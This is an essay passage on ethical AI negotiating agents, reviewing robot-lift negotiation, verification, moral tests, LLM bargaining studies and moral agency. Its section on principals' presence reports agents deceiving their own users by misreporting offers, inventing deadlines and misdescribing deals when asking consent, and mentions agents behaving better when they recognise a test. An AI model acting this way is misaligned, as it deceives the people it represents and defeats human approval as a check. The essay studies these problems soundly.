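*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, which builds on RobEthiChor, defends the utilitarian label in another way. A user's grades apply to everybody, so if Alice prioritises emergencies, her robot counts Bob's emergency the same as her own. The paper concludes that the method isn't a form of egoism, which is correct in the sense that the robot doesn't simply favour its own user.

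But Alice can apply her own standard consistently and still favour herself, by giving a high grade to injured people on the day she has a bad leg. Utilitarianism also requires everyone's well-being to count equally, and it doesn't when a user grades every condition except their own at 1.

RobEthiChor may be more accurately described as giving each user a veto to use according to their own moral views. This is a little like Scanlon's test, because it compares one person's claim with another's instead of adding up everyone's. But Scanlon asks what people could *reasonably* reject, whereas a robot rejects offers based on its user's grades, whether or not those grades are reasonable. The system would be a poor way to allocate a ventilator, but with decent users it could work well for lifts and corridors, where letting either person go first usually does no great wrong.

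### One robot with several users

In the self-negotiation framework, a single robot carries out the whole procedure. Suppose a robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who is with a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to a pharmacy. The robot holds both users' profiles and alternates between them, making an offer on behalf of one and judging it by the other's grades.

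| Give precedence to | Alice's grade | Bob's grade |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The user who interrupts always makes the first offer, so Bob opens with his age. By Alice's grades, his age is worth 2 and her own claim is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot refuses on her behalf. If the robot then puts forward her child, that is worth 5 by Bob's grades, against 4 for his age, so the robot accepts on his behalf. It carries on to the bathroom without needing to use Alice's urgency. Each user's grades support the result, even though the two users grade age quite differently.

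The framework's paper claims that an accepted offer gives an outcome that both users would consider the most ethical. This is true in the shopping centre but not when each user favours the other. In that derived case, the person who interrupts always gets the robot, because the interrupter makes the first offer and the other user gives way, so a considerate person would lose the robot to every other considerate person who interrupted.

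In this design the robot could easily spot the problem, because it has both profiles and could check both verdicts before it decides. The paper favors the step-by-step procedure because it lets the robot reason gradually and explain its decision. A robot could reason this way and still notice when the two users' views conflict, though a designer would have to decide what it should do next.

The tests resemble the earlier ones. Ten fictional users make 45 pairs, and each pair negotiated twice, with a different person interrupting each time. All 90 results matched the outcomes the researchers had worked out from the profiles. The decisions took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, mostly because the robot needed about a second to load the second user's data. As with RobEthiChor, the results show that the software follows the grades. The researchers again say they don't claim to guarantee behaviour that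 everyone would accept as ethical.

The paper also acknowledges that designers, in deciding which dispositions users can grade, may build their own ethics into the system without noticing. A user can't give priority to recently bereaved people if the app doesn't list them. The paper suggests that ethicists or groups of users help draw up the list. It leaves the handling of dishonest users for future work, and for now the framework relies on checks of some emergencies and otherwise assumes that people cooperate.

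The paper says that the framework supports negotiation among more than two users, but it tests only pairs. For larger groups, it proposes running several two-way negotiations and combining the results with a policy that nobody has designed yet. It also raises the question of what should happen if several people interrupt and agree on who should go first, but the current user disagrees.

A more basic difficulty follows from RobEthiChor's rule. Suppose Alice is injured, Bob is elderly and Nina has a small child.

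| | Injured (Alice) | Elderly (Bob) | With a small child (Nina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's grades | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Bob's grades | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Nina's grades | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Bob gives way to Alice because he ranks injury above age, and Alice wouldn't give way to him. For similar reasons, Nina gives way to Bob, and Alice gives way to Nina. So Alice goes before Bob, Bob before Nina, and Nina before Alice. As in Condorcet's voting example, the order of the comparisons then determines the result. The programmer who sets that order would choose who gets help, although every step would look like a voluntary agreement.

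### What the engineers still want to build

Autili and colleagues, who include some of the same engineers, want such systems to eventually treat ethical preferences as *runtime requirements*, which a system keeps monitoring and revising while it operates. Designers would specify how the system learns people's preferences, updates them and detects conflicts, instead of trying to set its ethical behaviour in advance.

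One reason is what they call *ethical uncertainty*. Even if the villagers clearly ask the drone's operators to respect their privacy, the request has no single correct interpretation. It might rule out any flight over a garden, or only flights low enough to recognise someone. What people find acceptable may also change with the season or after a local event. RobEthiChor addresses a small part of this problem by switching between airport grades and hospital grades, but the user has to enter both in advance.

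RobEthiChor falls short of several goals on this agenda because it adds up every consideration on one scale and leaves out people a decision affects indirectly. Autili and colleagues also ask how a system could learn from people's feedback without letting them manipulate it. Bob's false injury is an example of this problem.

They regard the negotiation itself as ethically significant, including who takes part, what the participants disclose and which protocol they use. The derived cases support this view. In one, the result depends entirely on who makes the first offer, which a programmer could easily decide without thinking of it as a moral question.

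Autili and colleagues say they don't offer a concrete solution, and some of their aims may be hard to reconcile with the existing design. They want a system to keep explicit records of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each decision, so that regulators and the people affected can inspect them later. RobEthiChor's robots, though, destroy the offers after each negotiation to protect their passengers' privacy. If Bob missed his flight and complained, the airport could tell him that the robots had reached no agreement, but it might have no record of what Alice's robot had disclosed or why his own had refused.

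## Testing whether agents meet the standard

The airport robots followed their passengers' grades in every run, but they would have followed any other grades just as well, so those runs only tested whether the software works. Judging the agents further requires other tests. All of the tests in use can give a bad agent a good result, usually because they don't check for the fault it has.

### Proving that an agent keeps its rules

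Suppose that one of six timetables for the shared generator would leave Carla worse off than no agreement, and that her agent must never accept it. An opponent that can propose any of the six in each of ten rounds has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences of offers, so testers could run her agent against a hundred opponents and still miss a mistake. *Formal verification* instead tries to prove that the agent always follows the rule. In one form of it, *model checking*, a program checks every state the agent can reach, and either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or produces a sequence of events that breaks it.

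Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied model checking to ethics in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. Their example was a program that controls an unmanned aircraft and has a ranked list of ethical principles. If every available plan violates some principle, the program should choose the plan whose violations rank as least serious. They proved that the program always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its ranking and its beliefs about the situation.

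The proof would also hold for a ranking that treated damage to buildings as worse than injury to people. It would still hold if the aircraft mistook a crowded field for an empty one and landed there. Similarly, engineers could prove that the research institute's agent never accepts an illegal drone route, but the drone would still fly low over the village, because that route is legal.

Model checking is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list the model's possible states in a form a checker could search. Engineers can instead put fixed code around the model and verify that code. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that the weakest models they tested accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. They recommend an automatic check on profits before such a model can commit to anything. A few lines of code could compare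 each contract with the principal's fallback, and an engineer could prove that those lines work. But the check would not stop a model from lying to get a profitable contract.

### Asking people whether they agree

Another way to test an agent is to compare its verdicts with people's. Anderson and Anderson (2014) did this for *GenEth*, a program that learns ethical principles from cases that ethicists have judged. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas, and the ethicists chose the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%.

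An agreement rate like this depends heavily on which cases are tested. Suppose that, of 100 deals in a test, 90 affect only the parties and 10 also harm outsiders. An agent that ignores outsiders could agree with the ethicists on the first 90 and still be wrong about all 10 that harm outsiders.

The verdict also depends on what the judges can see. A judge who sees only that a bicycle sold for $38 may reasonably find the price fair, without knowing that another agent sold the same bicycle for $65.

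In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) discussed a *moral Turing test*. A judge talks about moral questions with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart. The judge might recognise the machine because it is morally better than the person, so they also described a comparative version. In this version, the judge says which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if the judge picks the person at least as often.

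Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object in *Against the Moral Turing Test* that a moral Turing test rewards imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving plausible answers without adequate reasoning. The test also only holds machines to the standard of ordinary human conduct, though they might be capable of better. Arnold and Scheutz would rather designers built reasoning that people can inspect and that reliably predicts what the system will do.

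The objection about ordinary conduct is especially strong for bargaining. In the simulation Sherwood cites, 98% of the business students concealed how long they would need the part or lied about it. A judge comparing an agent with those students would find it easier to identify an honest agent than one that lied.

*Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) reports a modified version of the test in which 299 American adults read moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness, so the model passed the comparative version of the test. It failed the original version because participants did better than chance when asked to identify the source. Explaining well why an act is wrong is a different skill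 from refraining from it when a client wants a lower price, so these results are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would negotiate.

### Whether a better model gets a better deal

Anthropic studied how agents bargain by comparing prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of its four runs. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. By contrast, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively gained nothing measurable from it after Anthropic adjusted for their higher initial asking prices.

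*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Alibaba's Qwen models. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The choice of model made more difference for sellers than for buyers.

Liang and Xu show that this doesn't hold in general. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The prompts gave the agents the formulas for their profits but no advice on what to offer.

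Stronger models wasted less and accepted fewer loss-making contracts. The medium models accepted such contracts in 0.6% of negotiations, and the best models never did. Among models from the same company, the stronger model also tended to get a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

Across companies, a model's strength poorly predicted how well it bargained. Alibaba's best model did worst as a seller against other companies' best models, keeping only 27% of the gains. The effect also appeared when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

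| Provider | Buyer's average share when the model plays both sides |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Google | 50% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70% |

Both sides have equal ability in these negotiations, so the differences must come from how each model plays the two roles. A buyer who knows more than the seller may or may not be entitled to more than half. But the game was the same for all three companies, so 40% and 70% can't both be the right division.

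The largest influence on the division was how much value each agent's prompt said its principal lost with every round of delay. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. This fits the theory of alternating offers, in which the more patient party gets better terms. But a principal can tell an agent to bargain as if delay lost no value, even if the principal is actually impatient. Anthropic's finding that instructions made no difference may therefore apply only to instructions about tone.

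The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, which a developer might report as a success, but they took 2.98 rounds on average when the theoretical solution needed 1.25. Given the losses that Liang and Xu assumed for each delay, the slower agreements wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test, since delays between programs may reduce the gains very little.

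### When the principal is present

Most of these experiments give an agent its instructions and leave it alone, but in practice people will often check on their agents and approve the final deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what difference this makes. Eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families played seven bargaining games, including the sale of a bicycle, a division of $100 and a trade in camping supplies. Each model played each game 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 negotiations. The same model always represented both sides.

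Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. It briefed the agent, answered its questions and could accept or reject any deal, but it couldn't see what the agents said to each other. Only one side had a user. In a second version, the user replied throughout with phrases like "I'll leave it to you". In a third, it gave a proper briefing first and then replied with phrases like that.

| | No user | Passive user | User who only gives a briefing | User who takes part throughout |
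|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in that side's payout | – | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Negotiations with misconduct towards the agent's own user | – | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Negotiations with misconduct towards the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Misconduct towards the user included misreporting an offer, falsely claiming to have sent a counteroffer, and inventing a deadline. Misconduct towards the other side included making false statements about earlier offers and making promises about things outside the negotiation. The correlation between misconduct and the agents' payouts was close to zero.

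The higher payout benefits the user but is not evidence of better agreements. In five of the seven games, the two sides' payouts add up to a fixed amount whenever they agree. In the bicycle sale, for example, the seller gets the price minus $650 and the buyer gets $750 minus the price, so they share $100. Unless more negotiations ended in agreement, one side's gain came out of the other's share. In the remaining two games, both sides can gain by trading things they value differently, but the user made no significant difference to the payout overall.

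Agents with a user also made their principals sound less flexible than they were. One user described a figure as a strong target, not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents overstated their principals' firmness in this way in 17.35% of negotiations with a user and 2.92% without one. Pan and colleagues don't count this as misconduct, because it can be a legitimate negotiating tactic. It is a lie by Sherwood's definition if the agent does it to gain an advantage, and on his account it makes the process unfair.

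The results support the paper's title, at least for simulated users. Agents with a user opened with more demanding offers on average and conceded in smaller steps than agents without one. The 14.3% figure for misreporting to users can't show that having a user made agents less honest, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled when agents had a user, and about a third of that increase came from longer negotiations.

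The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the misconduct. Its labels mostly agreed with those of a researcher who labelled 20 of the negotiations by hand, but that is a small sample for checking the labels when some of the misconduct is rare.

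In a follow-up with four of the models, misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3% when the agent no longer had to ask for consent. Agents seem to misdescribe the deal when they ask for consent, which should worry anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. Letting the user read the whole exchange between the agents didn't help, though a simulated user may have less reason than a real one to check it.

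### What people ask their agents to do

An agent's conduct also depends on what its principal asks for, and people may ask for something different when they delegate. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People usually offer 40% to 50% and refuse offers of about 20%. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) uses this game and two other tasks to compare people who acted directly with people who set an agent's responses in advance.

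People were fairer when they programmed an agent, probably because they had to decide how to respond to every offer they might get, which led them to think in terms of general rules. But they were less fair to someone represented by an agent than to someone who played in person. In a market where everybody uses agents, both effects would operate at once, and we can't tell from the experiments which would be larger.

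In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) doubted that people who delegate become more ethical in general. They asked people whether they approved of tactics such as lying, withholding information and manipulating emotions. Some answered for themselves, and others were told their answers would guide an agent. People with little experience of negotiating accepted more deception when an agent would do it for them. Experienced negotiators were comfortable with deception in both cases.

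In another of their studies, participants set their agent's tactics, negotiated once against somebody else's agent, and could then change the settings before their own agent bargained for real money. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to let their agent lie. If this happens outside the laboratory, a tough agent also harms later negotiations, because the people who faced it let their own agents be more deceptive.

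*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured cheating directly. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program report them. Of these, one group told the program what to report for each possible roll, another chose examples for it to learn from, and a third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

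| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | About 15% |

In two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, participants cheated more the less exactly they had to say what the program should do. Someone who turned a dial towards profit, for example, did not have to write down that a two should become a six. The two experiments gave nearly the same figures.

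These findings can be reconciled because the experiments tested different behaviour. The ultimatum game tested how generous players were and gave them no opportunity to lie, whereas the die-rolling experiment tested honesty and involved no opponent. In both, people who spelled out a rule for every case behaved better than people who used the looser alternatives, although those who wrote rules for the die still cheated more than those who reported for themselves. RobEthiChor's app, which has passengers grade each kind of claim in advance, may therefore bring out better behaviour than an assistant whose user just tells it to get the lift.

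Written instructions fall in between. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for explicit rules. They didn't clearly ask the machine to cheat more than the human.

When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, about half the human agents reported honestly, even though they lost money by refusing, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always complied. A firm prohibition that mentioned the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment with them. This is worth doing because a market loses a protection if the agents never object to what their principals want.

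### Whether discussion makes a verdict fairer

The agents discussed so far pursue somebody's interests. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin tested whether two agents that argue about ethics can reach a fairer decision together than either would alone. The agents allocate scarce treatment among eight hospital patients. In the standard version, the hospital has three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three operating slots, 80 hours of nursing a week and limited amounts of two medicines.

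The first agent receives passages from a philosophical work that fits one of six ethical frameworks, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The second either has no framework or is prompted to favour patients who are white, young, male, rich and citizens. They argue for three rounds, proposing an allocation each time, and then each submits a final one. With 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent, there were 600 debates. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, openly available models that were already old when the paper came out in April 2026.

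To measure fairness, Chaki and colleagues first calculate the share of each patient's resource needs that is met. They then combine these shares differently for each framework. The Rawlsian score, for example, is the worst-off patient's share. When the first agent had read Rawls, the average scores were as follows.

| Whose final allocation | Opponent | Rawlsian score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Rawls's text | Agent with no framework | 0.668 |
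| Agent with no framework | Agent with Rawls's text | 0.371 |
| Agent with Rawls's text | Biased agent | 0.593 |
| Biased agent | Agent with Rawls's text | 0.061 |

The paper's subtitle calls fairness an emergent property of collaboration, and the paper claims that the agents' joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. These scores can't show that, because each agent's final proposal is scored separately and the statistical tests compare the two agents with each other. To support the claim, the tests would have to compare one shared decision with what each agent proposed before the debate.

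If anything, the biased opponent seems to have made the Rawlsian agent's proposals worse, since its score was lower against that opponent. The biased agent softened its position a little in some debates. In one, it began by giving a patient nothing and ended by allowing some medicine and nursing, but not the operation. Chaki and colleagues describe the effect as mitigation rather than conversion, which seems right. The evidence for it would be more convincing with a control in which the biased agent revised its plan three times without an opponent.

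A more serious flaw is that the measure itself counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount above zero. In the paper's example of a typical group, five patients need intensive care and there are three beds. Suppose the hospital denies a bed to two patients who each have four needs, and gives ventilators and operations to those who need them. It then gives every patient one hour of nursing a week and one unit of each medicine they need. The worst-off patients have three of their four needs met, so the Rawlsian score is 0.75, the highest possible for this group. The equality score, which is based only on nursing hours, is also perfect. Yet 72 hours of nursing go unused and most of the patients get almost no treatment.

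The agents' scores also bore little relation to the frameworks they had read. The agent that had read Rawls came fourth on the Rawlsian measure among the five frameworks with published results. The agent that had read Derek Parfit, who thought benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, came first on both the Rawlsian and the utilitarian measures. Chaki and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lean towards Parfit's view whatever they read. It could also mean that the measures don't capture the theories they are named after.

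The paper prints one debate in full, and it went badly. The hospital had 45 units of one medicine. In the first round, the agent with the ethical framework proposed a plan that used all 45 and had a Rawlsian score of 0.50. After three rounds, its plan used 50 units, its opponent's used 53, and its score had fallen to 0.25. Chaki and colleagues openly present this as a failure. But they exclude impossible allocations from their statistical tests, so those tests don't penalize an agent for allocating more medicine than the hospital has.

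They also use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to explain why the agents failed to agree on a fair outcome. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem applies to voting rules and similar procedures, so it doesn't explain why an agent gave away eight units of medicine that the hospital didn't have.

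There is better evidence that discussion changes moral verdicts, though not that it improves them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian et al., 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit several others, all six models found the harm more acceptable after discussion. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models instead became less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between the people involved.

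A utilitarian might welcome the change, but a contractualist like Scanlon would not. Either way, a model that passes a moral test on its own may give different answers when it talks to other models, so testers have to examine agents in the combinations people will use.

### A short test protocol

A tester can learn a good deal by running the same negotiation many times and changing one thing at a time. Carla and Dev's generator can serve as the example. The tester needs to know both people's true preferences, so the first trials have to use invented principals.

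1. **Swap roles.** Let the agents exchange principals, and separately change who makes the first offer. The agents fail if Carla's terms depend on which of them represents her or on who speaks first. By this standard most current models fail, since Liang and Xu found that reversing which company's model was the seller moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

2. **Vary the fallback.** Give Carla the offer of another generator, and check that her agent never accepts less than that offer is worth. Then remove the offer and let her threaten to damage Dev's refrigerator. An agent fails if it takes a deal worse than its fallback or ignores a real alternative, and also if it gives Carla better terms because of the threat. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) did badly on the simpler part. They tended to concede more when they had a good alternative and little time pressure, and less when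 they were in the weaker position.

3. **Add an affected outsider.** Tell both agents that the engine will keep a third neighbour awake under one of the timetables, and increase the harm from one night a month to every night. Neither Carla nor Dev should mention the neighbour in their instructions. The agents fail if they choose the noisy timetable just as often however bad it gets.

4. **Misreport a preference.** Have Dev exaggerate how much he needs the mornings, and judge the result by what he really wants. The agents fail if he does better by lying. Cognizant's arbiter fails by $25 when the buyer understates his ceiling, and RobEthiChor fails when Bob invents an injury.

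5. **Rescale utilities.** Describe Dev's preferences on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, and tell the agents that nothing else has changed. They fail if they pick a different timetable.

The fourth test is too strict to pass completely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can both guarantee honesty and complete every worthwhile sale when the buyer and seller each know only their own price limit and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both. So a tester should measure how much a liar gains and who bears the loss, and prefer the agents with which liars gain least.

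The fifth test is easy to misuse because Dev's numbers might also rise when he falls ill and needs the generator more. The tester therefore has to run one version in which only the scale changes and another in which Dev falls ill. Agents that respond to the illness but ignore the change of scale do better than any of the four bargaining rules, which use only the numbers.

Language models vary from run to run, so a few runs of each version aren't enough. If one party's share typically varies by 15 percentage points around its average, a tester needs about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Rare misconduct takes more runs to detect. At the 2.6% rate that Pan and colleagues found for agents without a user, there is a 7% chance of seeing none in 100 negotiations. A tester who sees none in 300 can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for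 that model and those games.

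## Whether the decision is the agents' own, and who answers for it

Agents that passed all five tests would have behaved well, but someone could still ask whether they had made an ethical decision. Suppose that Carla's and Dev's agents both turn down the noisy timetable, and the third neighbour sleeps equally well in either case. Carla's agent turns it down because the neighbour would lose sleep, while Dev's does so because its instructions subtract 3 points for any deal that leads to a complaint.

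### Doing right for the right reasons

The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* reproduces a passage in which Immanuel Kant discusses a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge an inexperienced customer. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but perhaps only because honesty is good for business. The philosopher Velleman compares a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with a second who would rather shortchange them and refrains only because it would be wrong. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's act has *moral worth*, the value that makes a right act a credit to the person who does it.

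In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) notes that one can judge an act and its motive separately. Giving to charity may be desirable purely because it makes people happier, yet a donor who wants that result deserves more praise than one who is thinking about taxes. On Arpaly's view, people deserve praise when they respond to what makes the act right. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while wrongly believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck can deserve praise because he responds to Jim as a person.

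Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, similarly holds that the reasons that move someone to act must be the reasons that justify the act. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, takes the stricter view that the person must know the act is right and do it out of concern for doing what is right.

Arpaly's standard would be the easier one for a program to meet, because the program wouldn't need a moral theory. It would only have to turn down the noisy timetable because of what the noise does to the neighbour. Dev's agent fails even this standard, because it would accept a noisy timetable worth 4 points more to Dev than the quiet one, and any noisy timetable if the neighbour were too timid to complain. The airport robot that let Bob take the lift fails too, since it would have given way to a celebrity just as readily if Alice had graded celebrities highly. If anyone deserves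 credit for that decision, Alice does, provided she gave emergencies a 5 because people in an emergency need help most.

A decision can be ethically correct without having moral worth. A cashier who gives the right change has acted correctly, whatever her motive. Someone judging a single agreement can therefore usually ignore why the agents made it. One exception is a settlement that includes an apology, which is worth little if nobody means it. The agents' reasons matter more to someone deciding whether to use them again, because agents that are honest only because it benefits them will stop being honest when it no longer does.

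### Whether a program can be a moral agent

Luciano Floridi, whose distinction between hard and soft ethics the engineers borrowed, set a low bar for moral agency in 2004 with J. W. Sanders. They proposed that something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. People can identify it as the source of some harm, and then repair it or switch it off, without blaming it.

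A negotiating program that learns from its deals would probably qualify. So would a pricing program that learned to form a cartel without ever taking its customers' interests into account. Floridi and Sanders could reply that this is the advantage of their definition, since people need to stop such a program even if no one is to blame. But then calling it a moral agent means only that it can do good or harm, whether or not it responds to moral reasons. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises a practical worry about the definition, which is that an agent might change its own programming so much that its designer would no longer be responsible for what it does.

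James Moor distinguished four levels, which he describes in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

- An *ethical impact agent* does things that have ethical consequences. Cognizant's arbiter is one, because its formula affects who gains from a sale.
- An *implicit ethical agent* reacts automatically in an ethical way to particular situations, like an agent with a fixed check that blocks illegal contracts.
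- An *explicit ethical agent* has general principles that it interprets to fit the situation. Jiminy, which weighs stakeholders' arguments, comes close to this.
- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgments about a wide variety of situations and can often justify them. Moor's example is an adult human, who also has consciousness and free will.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker ethical agents aren't agents at all. Even if that is right, Moor's levels are useful to engineers, because a program that can apply a principle to a new case is safer in some ways than one with a fixed list of forbidden deals. But a higher level shouldn't be taken to mean that the software is closer to being responsible for its decisions.

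Deborah Johnson denies that computers are moral agents in *Computer systems* (2006). She finds that they meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but fail the one concerning mental states. Even if we could describe a computer as having mental states, she argues, it wouldn't have intentions that arise from its own freedom. She still distinguishes computers from rocks, because people build their own purposes into computers. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computers to people who act on behalf of others, a comparison that fits negotiating agents well.

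Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the best reply to Johnson's point about mental states. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular. If a state counts as a belief or an intention because of its role in producing action, a program without consciousness could have beliefs and intentions. Semler doesn't claim that any existing program has everything moral agency requires.

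Johnson could still insist that freedom is required. But people's intentions also have causes, including their upbringing, and many philosophers think a person acts freely if they respond to reasons in the right way. If so, the dispute depends on whether programs can respond to reasons in that way.

### Moral reasons and moral talk

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models can't make decisions of their own. A model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and a sampling step selects one. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but this variation is random and doesn't make the answer the model's own. Keshet thinks responsibility requires commitments that an agent regards as its own. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. That would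 be a serious defect in a negotiator, whose work is largely making promises.

Some experiments support this suspicion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified more than 600 responses by 13 models to six moral dilemmas. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Unlike people's answers, every model's answers fell mostly in the two highest stages. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices, so a good moral argument from an agent is weak evidence about the deal it will make.

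*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. An agent that did this in a negotiation could lead each side to believe that the agent shared its values. But the paper also describes studies that found moral categories in models' internal activity, so models may be doing more than choosing words to suit the listener.

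Keshet's description of the mechanism doesn't settle the question either, because a person may act for a reason even if we can describe their decision entirely in terms of nerve cells. Keshet replies that the right functions aren't enough, because a system's states must also mean something to the system itself. It is hard to say what evidence could show that they do.

Rawls's idea of a sense of justice requires people to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take this to mean keeping to the principles in a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking them would be advantageous. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand proof of a machine's. But one could test whether a machine keeps to its principles, and more easily than with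 a person, by putting the same system in the majority in one vote and the minority in the next. It might behave better if it recognises the test, however. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have the capacities that Rawls requires.

*Against Coercion* (2026) adopts a weaker standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets it if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a good reason to act differently and would act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably respond to reasons to some extent, since they couldn't help users without keeping track of what users want.

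But a ruthless negotiator also knows what the client wants. A harder test is whether an agent responds to a reason its client would rather ignore. The older models in the die-rolling experiments nearly always failed this test when told to cheat as much as possible. Even a refusal could come from a trained habit of refusing certain requests rather than from concern for the person who would be cheated. To tell which, a tester would have to change the wording and the stakes while keeping the harm the same.

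*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a distinction researchers now draw between *moral performance*, which is producing acceptable answers, and *moral competence*, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. There is good evidence of moral performance in current models, but much less of moral competence. For now, when people say two agents decided ethically, the safest interpretation is that the people who built and instructed them made good choices.

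### Who answers for a bad agreement

Someone harmed by an agreement may want an explanation, an apology or money. An agent might give the explanation, but it has no money of its own, and blaming it does it no harm. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that even genuine artificial moral agents shouldn't take on every moral role if they lack consciousness. One reason is that some forms of responsibility may require an agent that has feelings and can be harmed.

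The principal is the obvious person to hold responsible. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why the law usually holds people to what their human agents agree to. If principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, nobody could safely deal with an agent. The same reasoning applies when the agent is a program. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility, but it makes the company that connects the agent to a language model accountable for acting on the model's replies.

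A principal can be bound by a contract without being to blame for it, and she may have to pay for a deal that she had no way to foresee. She could sue a careless human agent, but she can't sue a program, so her claim has to be against its developer or its *deployer*, the company that offers it to the public. Some scholars would give agents a limited legal personality, so that they could enter contracts and be liable themselves. According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior rejects this and would hold the developer or maker accountable. Lior's position seems better for victims, because a company could otherwise put its riskiest deals in the name of an agent that owned nothing.

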